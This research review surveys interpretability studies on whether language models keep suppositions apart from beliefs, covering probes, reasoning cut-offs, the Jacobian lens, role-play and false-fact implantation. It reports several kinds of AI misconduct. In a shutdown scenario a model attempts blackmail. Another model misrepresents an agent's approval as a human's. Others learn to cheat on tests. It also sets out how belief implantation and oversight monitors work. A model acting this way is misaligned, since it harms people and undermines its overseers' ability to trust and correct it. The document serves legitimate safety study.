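The data don't rule out a small effect. The 95% interval around 0.521 runs from 0.480 to 0.557, and Sion estimated that even a new test with about 600 groups of mazes would have only a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02. The experiment also used only one simple kind of probe, at one layer and one position. The probe could detect the chosen route, but information about the rejected route might take a different form or be at other tokens.

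The accuracy of 0.703 suggests that Gemma encodes something about the rejected route in some circumstances. When Gemma read the differing lines before the labels, its activations at the labels could reflect which place continued. Those activations alone gave an accuracy of only 0.445, so the probe seems to have gained from combining them with the activation before the answer. Sion made this comparison after seeing the results, and the controls may have suited these mazes less well than the probe did.

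Gemma may also not have needed to trace the rejected route. It could find the largest reward in the prompt and work backwards to the first move that leads there, choosing A without working out where Kite and Lamp led. If so, a true absence of any representation of the rejected route would reflect a shortcut that the task allows, and the model might still trace both routes when it had to. A penalty on every step would remove the shortcut, because the model would need to add up the rewards and penalties along both routes to compare them.

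Information about the chosen route was easier to find. Sion's probe identified the continuation of that route 71% of the time in mazes where the relevant label activations were again identical. This suggests that a model may keep the route it will take more accessible than the one it has rejected, but the result comes from only 26 groups of mazes that Sion selected afterwards.

Sion did not test processing or guidance, and even a successful probe would not have settled either question. To test guidance, researchers could find the part of the activations that represents the reward at the end of route B and edit it to represent a larger reward than A's, leaving the prompt unchanged. If the model then answered "B", its representation of the reward for an option it would otherwise reject would have changed its choice.

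## Alternatives considered during step-by-step reasoning

Gemma had to answer Sion's mazes with a single letter, so it could compare routes only in its activations. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so they can also compare alternatives in text. If asked whether the owner of the blue cup should paint it red, a reasoning model might write: "Maybe she should paint it. Then it would go to Ben. No, she wants Anna to have it, so she should leave it blue."

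The example contains a premise the model doesn't accept, a conclusion drawn from it, and a choice that depends on the conclusion. The text also remains available, because every later token can attend to it. In these respects it resembles the workspace that Nichols and Stich describe. But only the wording separates what is supposed from what is real, so the model has to rely on "maybe" and "would" to tell that the cup isn't actually going to Ben. This is closer to Leslie's marks than to a separate workspace.

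The model might also have settled on "leave it blue" before writing anything, in which case the comparison it wrote had no effect on the choice. To rule this out, researchers need to know what the model would have answered at each point in its reasoning.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off models' reasoning after each sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the answer. They measured the model's confidence in whatever answer was leading, which is p₀ with no reasoning and pₙ with all of it. They count the model as having a guess once its confidence passes the midpoint:

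τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

If p₀ is 0.2 and pₙ is 1.0, the threshold is 0.6. Say a model eventually answers "15". If it would answer "12" with 0.8 confidence after five sentences, it has a mid-guess at that point. When it would answer "15" with confidence above 0.6, it has a final guess.

Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. Confidence usually jumped instead of rising gradually. On one set of maths problems, the largest rise from a single sentence in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

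Some models changed their answers before the boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, intermediate answers had an average probability of 0.69, and reasoning that contained one was more than twice as long as reasoning that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same maths problem twice, typically 71% of the intermediate answers found in either attempt appeared in both. The intermediate answers therefore depend mostly on the problem and not on chance differences in wording.

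A mid-guess, the answer a model gives when its reasoning is cut short, may be something the model believes at that moment. If the model writes "Suppose the answer is 12" and then has to answer at once, it may say "12" because the text offers no other candidate, or because it has judged, for the moment, that 12 is right. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer it might have kept deliberating about. A system that judges, finds a mistake and judges again doesn't need a separate workspace for possibilities it hasn't accepted. Proofs by contradiction would make a better test, because they start from a premise the writer expects to reject. If a model cut off in the middle of such a proof gave the supposed value as its answer, it would not have been keeping the supposition separate from what it accepts.

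The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition maths problems, to see which parts of the text influence the answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary altered | Answer unchanged, numbers after the boundary altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The account predicts that considered content influences choices, and the text before the boundary clearly influenced the answer. The difference between the columns is harder to interpret because the researchers deleted everything after the boundary when they altered the earlier numbers, so the model had no later text in which to catch the errors. When they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier reasoning intact. Altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of answers, so the text after the boundary also affects the answer.

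### Answers readable from the first step

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's eventual answer from part of its reasoning: applying a probe to its activations, stopping it and making it answer, and having a second language model (a monitor) read the text so far and report whether the first had indicated an answer. A probe on a single token's activation did little better than chance. The successful probes combined activations from across the reasoning and learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

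On MMLU questions, which mostly require factual recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a measure that compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise as the text gets longer, and is near zero when both rise at the same rate.

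| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

So the contrast between easy and hard questions is very sharp in DeepSeek-R1 but only moderate in GPT-OSS.

Scalena and colleagues found instead that the point of commitment depends mainly on the model's family rather than the task's difficulty. The two results may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every problem that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removes most cases where an answer would be readable from the first step.

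Boppana and colleagues describe reasoning as performative if the model is already confident but its text doesn't reveal this. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in option B stayed above 90%. This isn't evidence that the model failed to consider the other options, though the text may have been useless, because if containment held, the probe's confidence would stay steady while the model considered them. But the probe was trained only to predict the final answer, so it can't show whether the model represented the other three options or merely wrote about them.

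On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed at about the same time as the text. DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that is right for Python 2, then wrote that the question specified Python 3. Across the MMLU questions, expressions of reconsideration or sudden realisation appeared in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% of steps otherwise. The abstract's claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts seems too strong for a ratio of about two to one. Boppana and colleagues also found no consistent order between reconsiderations and shifts in the probe. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow the shifts, while GPT-OSS's tended to come first, and both patterns changed with the size of the window. A written "no, wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model has just dropped a candidate answer.

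### A probe for provisional answers

For the separate-workspace account, the most relevant question is whether activations distinguish a candidate the model is trying out from an answer it has accepted. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to classify each step as no guess, mid-guess or final guess. A probe for gpt-oss-20b trained on one set of maths problems detected the boundary at most two steps late in 92% of new problems from the same set, and fired too early in 6%. Probes also worked on logic and science questions, though less consistently. For Qwen3-14B, the rate of early firing on other datasets ranged from 0% to 21%.

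If the probe can distinguish a mid-guess from a final guess, it comes close to detecting whether the model has accepted a candidate. But much of the reasoning goes from no guess to the final one without a mid-guess, so a probe that detected only whether the model had any answer would often stop in the right place. The labels also depend on hindsight, because a mid-guess is defined as one the model later abandons. A probe might detect that 12 is wrong, or that the calculation is unfinished, without detecting the model's attitude towards 12. Researchers could check this by scoring the probe only on steps where the model has a confident guess, with equal numbers of mistaken guesses that it keeps and mistaken guesses that it drops.

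### The Jacobian lens

A model could also hold a candidate for several steps in its activations, without writing it down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Anthropic's Claude models for content that the models could put into words but hadn't. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once, and that this is the information people can report and reason with.

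The global workspace makes information widely available whether or not the system believes it, so unlike the Possible World Box, it could contain facts, suppositions, goals and idle associations together. Evidence that a model has a global workspace is therefore not by itself evidence for the separate-workspace account.

To find such content, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ affects the model's final activations, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of such effects, giving the change in each output number for a small change in each input number, is called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and a thousand varied texts:

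J⁽ℓ⁾ = average of ∂h⁽final⁾(t′) / ∂h⁽ℓ⁾(t), for t′ ≥ t

They then multiply an activation h by this average, rescale it, and apply the model's usual output step W:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J⁽ℓ⁾h))

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. A direction might lead to the word "spider" in one text by accident, so the method averages over many texts to find directions that are more likely to carry the concept in a form the model can report. Each word has its own direction, called a lens vector, and the J-space consists of the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

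The researchers can also use lens vectors to edit activations. If an activation has a component of 4 along the vector for "spider" and 1 along the vector for "ant", they can swap the two numbers and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Holding a concept without saying it

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model copied the sentence correctly. At a word in the middle of the sentence, the lens listed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither number appeared in the output.

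To show that models use such content, the researchers gave the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to have used the animal to find the number, because swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This makes it less likely that the animal swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6".

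Choosing directions for their effect on words and then finding that they affect words is somewhat circular. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built separate probes for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the expected answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part produced the expected answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

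The model can also use one representation of a concept to answer different questions. Replacing its representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the capital, language and continent it gave. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It succeeded most often for countries and least often for numbers. This gives some support to the prediction of a shared format, but the model accepted all these concepts for the question at hand and was not prompted to suppose anything false.

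The results on choice have a similar limit. The model saw a record of choices between A and B that ended in A. It then read that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat or switch. The lens listed words like "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one, and exchanging them reversed the choice. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly. So the J-space contained the strategy the model selected, but the experiment gives little sign that it also contained the one the model rejected. The corresponding test for the blue cup example would be to let the model silently work out where a red cup would go, replace "Ben" with "Anna" in the J-space, and see whether the model now told the owner that painting the cup was fine.

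Unspoken content, including what a model would say if asked, can affect behaviour in longer tasks too. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions in cases where an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers deleted 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same deletion left the original model's score at 0.25.

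Writing and silent reasoning seem partly interchangeable. When the researchers deleted the most active lens vectors at every token, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at answering school maths problems directly, but it did much better when it could write out the steps. They infer that the written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

The main experiments all use Claude models, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces open-source code and an online demonstration that let outsiders apply the method to models with public weights.

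### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens vectors are active at a typical token, and that they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. The number of separate ideas is probably lower. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens at any comma, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to have been representing the category through its members.

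If ten colours appear in the lens, the model might be weighing ten possible colours for a cup, or the colours might appear only because the text is about colour. The list alone therefore doesn't show that the model is considering many alternatives.

The account also predicts that a supposition persists until the text drops it. In lists made of four blocks, each from a different category, words from one category stayed in the lens throughout their block and disappeared within a few words of the next. This seems to fit the prediction, but unrelated words dropped out almost at once, even though nothing in the text cancelled them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model can retrieve earlier activations through attention, so its workspace doesn't need to maintain them. This agrees with the evidence from Steele and colleagues that models go back to a supposition when a question requires it.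 In the cup example, we could follow "red" through several sentences about bowls. If it vanished from the lens and came back when the question mentioned the supposed cup, the model would be retrieving the supposition rather than holding it.

### Several branches in one vector

When a reasoning model writes a word, it reduces a whole activation to one token, so if the activation favours two next steps, the text usually shows only one. Some researchers avoid this by feeding the model's last activation vector back in as the next input, so that it reasons in continuous vectors instead of words. A single vector could then represent several branches of a search at once.

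*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a mathematical construction in which a single vector represents all the nodes reached so far in a graph search. Suppose a graph has the connections S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, D→G and F→H, and the task is to determine whether G or H can be reached from S. Each node has its own vector of length one, at right angles to the others. The reasoning vector starts as the vector for S. At each step, attention finds every connection that starts from a node already in the sum and adds the node it leads to. The network then evens out the weights of the nodes in the sum.

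| Step | Places in the sum | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 |
| 1 | S, A, B | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, G | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

After three steps, the vector's product with G is 0.41 and its product with H is zero, so the answer is G. A model that wrote one place at a time might have gone from S to A to C, found a dead end, and had to start again.

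The construction proves that a network could follow several branches at once, but not that trained language models do. It also represents less than a set of suppositions would. If C is in the sum, then C can be reached from S, which is a fact and not a supposition. The vector doesn't record that the path to C goes through A. If a model added together *red*, *green*, *Ben* and *Anna* while comparing two colours for the cup, the sum wouldn't show who gets the cup if it is red and who gets it if it is green. To keep the alternatives separate, the model would need extra directions that tie each conclusion to its premise.

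An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that ordinary models tend to settle on one branch when given a mixture. They replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This may not apply to models trained to reason in continuous vectors, which these were not, or to search, which doesn't require settling on one option the way an ambiguous word in a sentence does. In another test, a model told to think about two concepts could represent both at the same token, but it had difficulty doing a multi-step calculation while representing another concept. Comparing two options is more like doing the calculation, since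 the model has to draw conclusions from one option while still representing the other.

### Considered content and accepted content

Anthropic explains that an active J-space pattern means "just that the word is on its mind". This is close to entertaining an idea and much weaker than judging it true. A concept appeared in the lens nearly as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. The concept became clearly rarer only when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task.

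The lens also doesn't show how concepts fit together. Gurnee and colleagues compare its output to a bag of concepts, which may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not the relations between them. This is the problem Chalmers raised about lists of active concepts. A more elaborate version, the oracle lens, produces short phrases, such as "blackmail him by revealing", instead of single words. A phrase shows which concepts belong together, but it still doesn't show whether the model intends the action or is thinking about someone else taking it.

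Other words in the lens might represent the missing attitude. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turns, but not when it spoke as Claude. If such words affected how the rest of the network treated the content, they would be a candidate for the general mark that the separate-workspace account predicts.

The best evidence for this comes from a staged scenario in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the lens vectors for these and about 25 related words and fragments, including "hypoth" and "simulation". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the deletion and in 13 afterwards. It wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs before the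 deletion and 3% afterwards.

This fits the idea that some activations mark content as unreal and so limit its effect on action. However, the deletion probably removed a judgement that the emails were fake, not a mark of supposition. The model also still refused blackmail in 167 of the 180 runs, often on ethical grounds. To show that these words in particular were responsible, researchers would also need to test the effect of deleting an equal number of unrelated vectors. The cup example would distinguish a mark from a judgement more clearly. After "Suppose the cup were red", researchers could delete the vectors for "hypothetical", "imagine" and similar words, then ask about the real cup. If the model began to answer "red", the deleted vectors would have been keeping the supposition separate from the facts.

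### What a monitor can conclude

Developers would like to monitor models for harmful plans, but words in the lens that suggest such a plan can appear even when the model doesn't act on them. In the blackmail scenario, the lens listed "leverage", "blackmail" and "threatening" before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything. The unaltered model never attempted blackmail, so a monitor that treated these words as evidence of a plan would have raised only false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues take these words to include the model's consideration of coercion as a response. The words might also describe the situation in the emails, which would suggest blackmail to most readers.

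In two other cases, the lens listed nearly the same words although one model was recognising a deception and the other was carrying one out. It listed "fake" and "fraud" when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that someone had fabricated to manipulate it. It listed them again when Claude Opus 4.6 had a subordinate agent approve one of its actions and then presented this as a person's approval. Only the surrounding text and the model's behaviour distinguish the two cases.

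A flag is more informative when nothing in the prompt suggests the word. Gurnee and colleagues gave ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. At the start of its replies, the lens often listed words such as "secretly" and "trick", but it listed almost none for a normally trained version. This difference rules out the prompt as the source, but it doesn't show that the words represented an intention. They were already common after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before it learned to cheat in later training. At that stage, they might have reflected what the model had read.

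Combining methods could help distinguish a model that is only considering blackmail from one that has decided on it. A monitor that finds "blackmail" in the lens could stop the model at that point, ask it to choose an action, and repeat this as the reasoning continues, much as Scalena and colleagues do with maths answers. The model should choose blackmail consistently if it has decided on it, and something else if it is only considering it. To find out whether any readout of the activations can show this difference without stopping the model, researchers would need pairs of transcripts in which the model considers the same harmful act in nearly the same words, then rejects it in one and carries it out in the other.

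## When supposed content changes what a model treats as true

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights. If a text supposes that cakes bake at 450°F, the model may answer as if they did until the text ends, but the next conversation starts from the same weights and the usual 350°F. Training does change the weights, so a model trained on thousands of documents about 450°F cakes may carry the claim into every later conversation. A model can therefore come to treat supposed content as true either within one context or through changes to its weights. Most of the evidence about contexts comes from role-play, because a model playing a character has to assert things it would otherwise deny. The evidence about weights comes mainly from training models on false documents.

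### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that plays a character, such as Charles Darwin, comes to represent the character's mistaken beliefs as true. The personas were ten historical figures and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 falsehoods the person would probably have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. The truth scores of both sets would rise if role-playing made the model more credulous in general, but only those of the first set would rise if the model took on the character's beliefs.

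They compared five ways of changing the model:

- A system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, described the character's era, style and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life without naming the person.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training began from a short written description of the character's voice and worldview. It taught the model to prefer replies in character to its own replies out of character, then trained it on self-descriptions written as the character.
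- Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The material here was bad medical advice, and the model played no historical character.

The first two methods leave the weights unchanged. To compare models, the researchers rescaled the scores from each truth probe:

truth score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

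Here, s is the probe's raw score for a statement, and s_false and s_true are its average scores for known false and true statements. A rise of 0.28 is therefore 28% of the distance from the false average to the true average.

They also tested behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the model's own earlier reply, then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

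| Training | Rise in truth score | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The truth-score figures are not fully comparable. The +0.05 is the rise for the persona's falsehoods, and the +0.28 is the rise for falsehoods about historical atrocities. The +0.12 is how much more scores rose for the persona's falsehoods than for the matched ones at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, this difference was +0.20. The 56% covers 13 kinds of statement, including plain factual errors unrelated to harm.

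Persona fine-tuning fits containment best. When asked who it was, the model answered as the character 98% of the time, but it usually gave up the character's errors when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. It wasn't simply agreeing with the user, because 65% of the time it defended claims that were both true and accepted in the character's day.

At layer 30, a system prompt lowered the raw probe scores of every kind of statement, including simple truths. It lowered the matched falsehoods by 1.88 on average but the persona's own falsehoods by only 0.91. The prompt therefore raised the persona's falsehoods relative to the matched ones without making them look true.

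Some of this relative gain may not come from the persona. With 32 biographical examples, the persona's falsehoods gained 0.88 relative to the matched falsehoods. Examples about other people's lives produced a gain of 0.67, and neutral encyclopaedia facts produced a gain of about 0.33. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the persona's own biography produced a gain.

### What emergent misalignment adds

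Training a model on bad medical advice raised the truth scores of statements denying documented atrocities by 0.29 and those of statements praising the people responsible by 0.27. The scores of plain factual errors rose by only 0.01. The model's representations had therefore shifted on subjects that were not part of this training, although it gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended test questions.

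Nobody had asked this model to suppose anything, so the shift was not caused by a supposition changing what it treats as true. The comparison is useful because it shows that training can shift truth scores much further than persona fine-tuning did. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's associations between harm, authority and truth.

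The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference. With about 7,000 training examples each, a model trained to play Ada Lovelace shifted by 0.17 and defended 3% of its claims, while a misaligned model shifted by 0.44 and defended 46%. However, the control used only one character, and in the main results a misaligned model trained on the same number of examples shifted by 0.28, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

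### Why character training looks more like belief in behaviour

Character training made Llama defend its persona's errors about as often as emergent misalignment made it defend falsehoods, but the measured shift in the truth score was smaller. This may be partly because character training teaches the model to prefer the character's replies to an assistant's, and an assistant typically backs down politely when a user mentions experts. The model could learn to keep defending claims about the aether without changing what it treats as true.

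Sturgeon and colleagues also kept the persona's system prompt in place when they tested these models, so their results don't show whether a character-trained model would defend the same errors in its own voice.

Greater persistence is probably not the whole explanation. The character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. In the larger model, character training also lowered truth scores for facts that people in the persona's era rejected, relative to facts they accepted. Persona fine-tuning did not have this effect.

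The probe may also understate the change. Training can rotate the truth direction, so that a probe fitted to the original model no longer aligns with it. If the cosine between the old and new directions, which measures how closely they align, is 0.4, a shift of one unit along the new direction registers as only 0.4 on the old probe. The average cosine was 0.4 for character training at layer 56, compared with 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.58 for emergent misalignment.

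The size of the character-training effect depends heavily on how the researchers corrected for this. At layer 56, the persona's falsehoods gained 0.04 relative to the matched ones with the original probe and scale, 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, and 0.39 with the original direction and a recalculated scale. The effect was positive each time, but it could be anywhere from negligible to larger than the +0.28 for emergent misalignment (which measures something different). The contrast between behaviour and the probe may therefore result partly from how the effect was measured.

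Whether the persona-tuned models defended a statement was only weakly related to its probe score. They defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. Factors other than the probe score account for most of the variation.

### Conversations that reverse the truth direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes without any training. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and recorded its activations as it processed each possible answer. They then trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For each set of questions, they added up the differences between the probe's scores φ for the right answer a⁺ and the wrong answer a⁻:

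margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If the probe scores the right answer to a question 2 and the wrong one −1, that question contributes 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1.5, the question contributes −2.5, and the probe now ranks the wrong answer as more factual.

Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. Their first probe's scores then reversed on questions about basic science. Gemma's beliefs about science had probably not changed, so the probe seemed to be detecting which answer suited the situation, not which was true. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones in both cases.

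They used this second probe in two conversations that other models or people had written, replaying them as though Gemma had produced the replies. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions about the topic of conversation became negative. A conversation that Gemma itself had produced gave a similar result. Gemma's accuracy changed in the same way:

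| Questions about | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The questions about consciousness are a weak test of factual belief because the researchers count it as factual for the model to deny having conscious experience, which many philosophers regard as unsettled. The change was larger on the chakras questions, which have clearer answers. The model also became less accurate about its identity, which suggests that the effect can reach neighbouring topics. This evidence is limited, though, because a model that has just called itself a god has already been discussing its identity.

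When two copies of a model argued in the text about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth with the side Gemma was taking. Stories had much less effect. The researchers replayed conversations in which Gemma appears to write a story at the user's request, though Gemini 2.5 had drafted the stories. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, Gemma's scores for questions about the story's claims barely moved. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model with Gemma's own name becoming conscious, but still far less than in the role-play conversations.

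Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's pretence was more explicit in the stories than in the role-play. The timing of the questions may also matter. The user asked about the sun after the story had ended, when Gemma was answering as an assistant again, but the questions about chakras came during the role-play. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the question about the sun to a character while the story is still going, and by asking about chakras after the user has announced that the role-play is over.

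### Changed beliefs or a changed meaning

Neither a change in Gemma's beliefs nor a failure of the probe explains all the results behind the reversed scores. If Gemma had formed a lasting belief that it was conscious, the scores should not have followed each speaker in the argument. The probe also still ranked answers about general facts correctly, which it should not have done if its direction had stopped representing truth altogether.

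The results fit better if the direction represents what counts as true for the current speaker and context. This matches what Schouten and colleagues found when they placed premises before a science question. The direction appears to represent truth on general facts because Gemma's role and its ordinary view agree there. They differ on chakras, where the probe's score follows the role. Containment may still hold here, but this probe could not show it, because the model's ordinary view would have to be represented elsewhere in the activations.

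The strongest objection is that Gemma may have no separate view during the conversation. Training a probe on opposite-day questions makes it robust only to that kind of reversal, so the failure to find a stable truth direction doesn't show that none exists. But nobody has found one for these conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier claims. The scores moved back towards the facts, but by less than they had moved away during the argument. The earlier claims could still have been having some effect, or one exchange may not have been enough to make the model drop the role.

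Persona prompts, by contrast, barely moved Llama's scores on the calibrated scale. The texts differ, as well as the models and probes. A prompt that assigns Darwin's era and manner contains no argument for the aether, whereas in the chakras conversation the model defends the claims at length. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and did not show that the probe's direction affects Gemma's answers. They did find that steering the model's activations at an earlier point in the text could change its answers in opposite ways at different stages of a conversation, so a fixed direction is unreliable for controlling the model's answers as well as for measuring what it treats as true.

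### Making a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to permanently change what a model treats as true. They proposed three tests of how deeply a model has adopted a new claim. The model should use the claim in related tasks, keep it when challenged, and represent it the way it represents genuine knowledge.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to obvious errors such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, chosen as the most convincing of 20. The second edited the parts of the network associated with a fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web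 pages.

For the cake claim, the tests included writing code for a smart oven, describing heat safety in a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the false claims in such tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the claims, but the document-trained models mostly kept them, even when a second model argued against the claims for four turns or the prompt included a warning that the model had just learned something false. Direct editing did badly on most tests.

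Like someone who supposes that cakes bake at 450°F, the prompted model draws conclusions from the claim but abandons it when told to answer according to what it really believes. Yet a standard truth probe classified most of the prompted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, so Slocum and colleagues could not have distinguished a premise from a belief using the probe alone.

They also looked for any direction that could distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained each probe on all but one topic and tested it on the topic left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Training on documents had thus made some claims indistinguishable from knowledge on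 this test, but not the less plausible ones.

When Slocum and colleagues broke one of these probes into features, some of the features that counted against truth were associated with hypothetical scenarios. Implanted falsehoods might therefore resemble hypotheticals inside the model, even though the documents presented them as fact. That would be some evidence that models have a general mark for supposition. But other features responded to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages. The probe may have picked up this difference in style instead of the model's disbelief.

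Training on implausible claims also produced inconsistent behaviour. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the error in a text. This looks like supposition because the model reasons from a claim it can reject, but the physics problems contained no instruction to suppose that the law was true. The training had given the model two incompatible responses, and the wording of the request determined which one it gave.

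### Accepting whatever the prompt states

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model treat new claims as true without retraining it for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, most of them false, with each claim in a special tag before its documents. They then put new false claims in the tag and tested whether the model treated them as its own knowledge.

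The original model sometimes went along with a fact in the tag, but it almost always named the prompt as the source. This is close to how the separate-workspace account predicts a model will treat a supposition, using the content while keeping track of where it came from. The training was meant to remove that attribution. In tests on simple questions, the model acted on new false facts 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

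Sutradhar and Roger then used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten words the activations most favoured. They took this count just after the tag and averaged it over layers 16 to 28.

| Model | Fact | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False, in the tag | 0.534 |
| Original | True, in the tag | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
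| Trained on documents about one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | New false fact, in the tag | 0.013 |

The original model registered a false fact as false but could still use it, which is good evidence that the fact was contained within its context. After the training, that sign of disbelief nearly disappeared. The standard probe classified prompted falsehoods as true in Llama, but this does not necessarily contradict the original model's result, because the two methods measure different things and those prompts included arguments for their claims, whereas the tag contained a single sentence.

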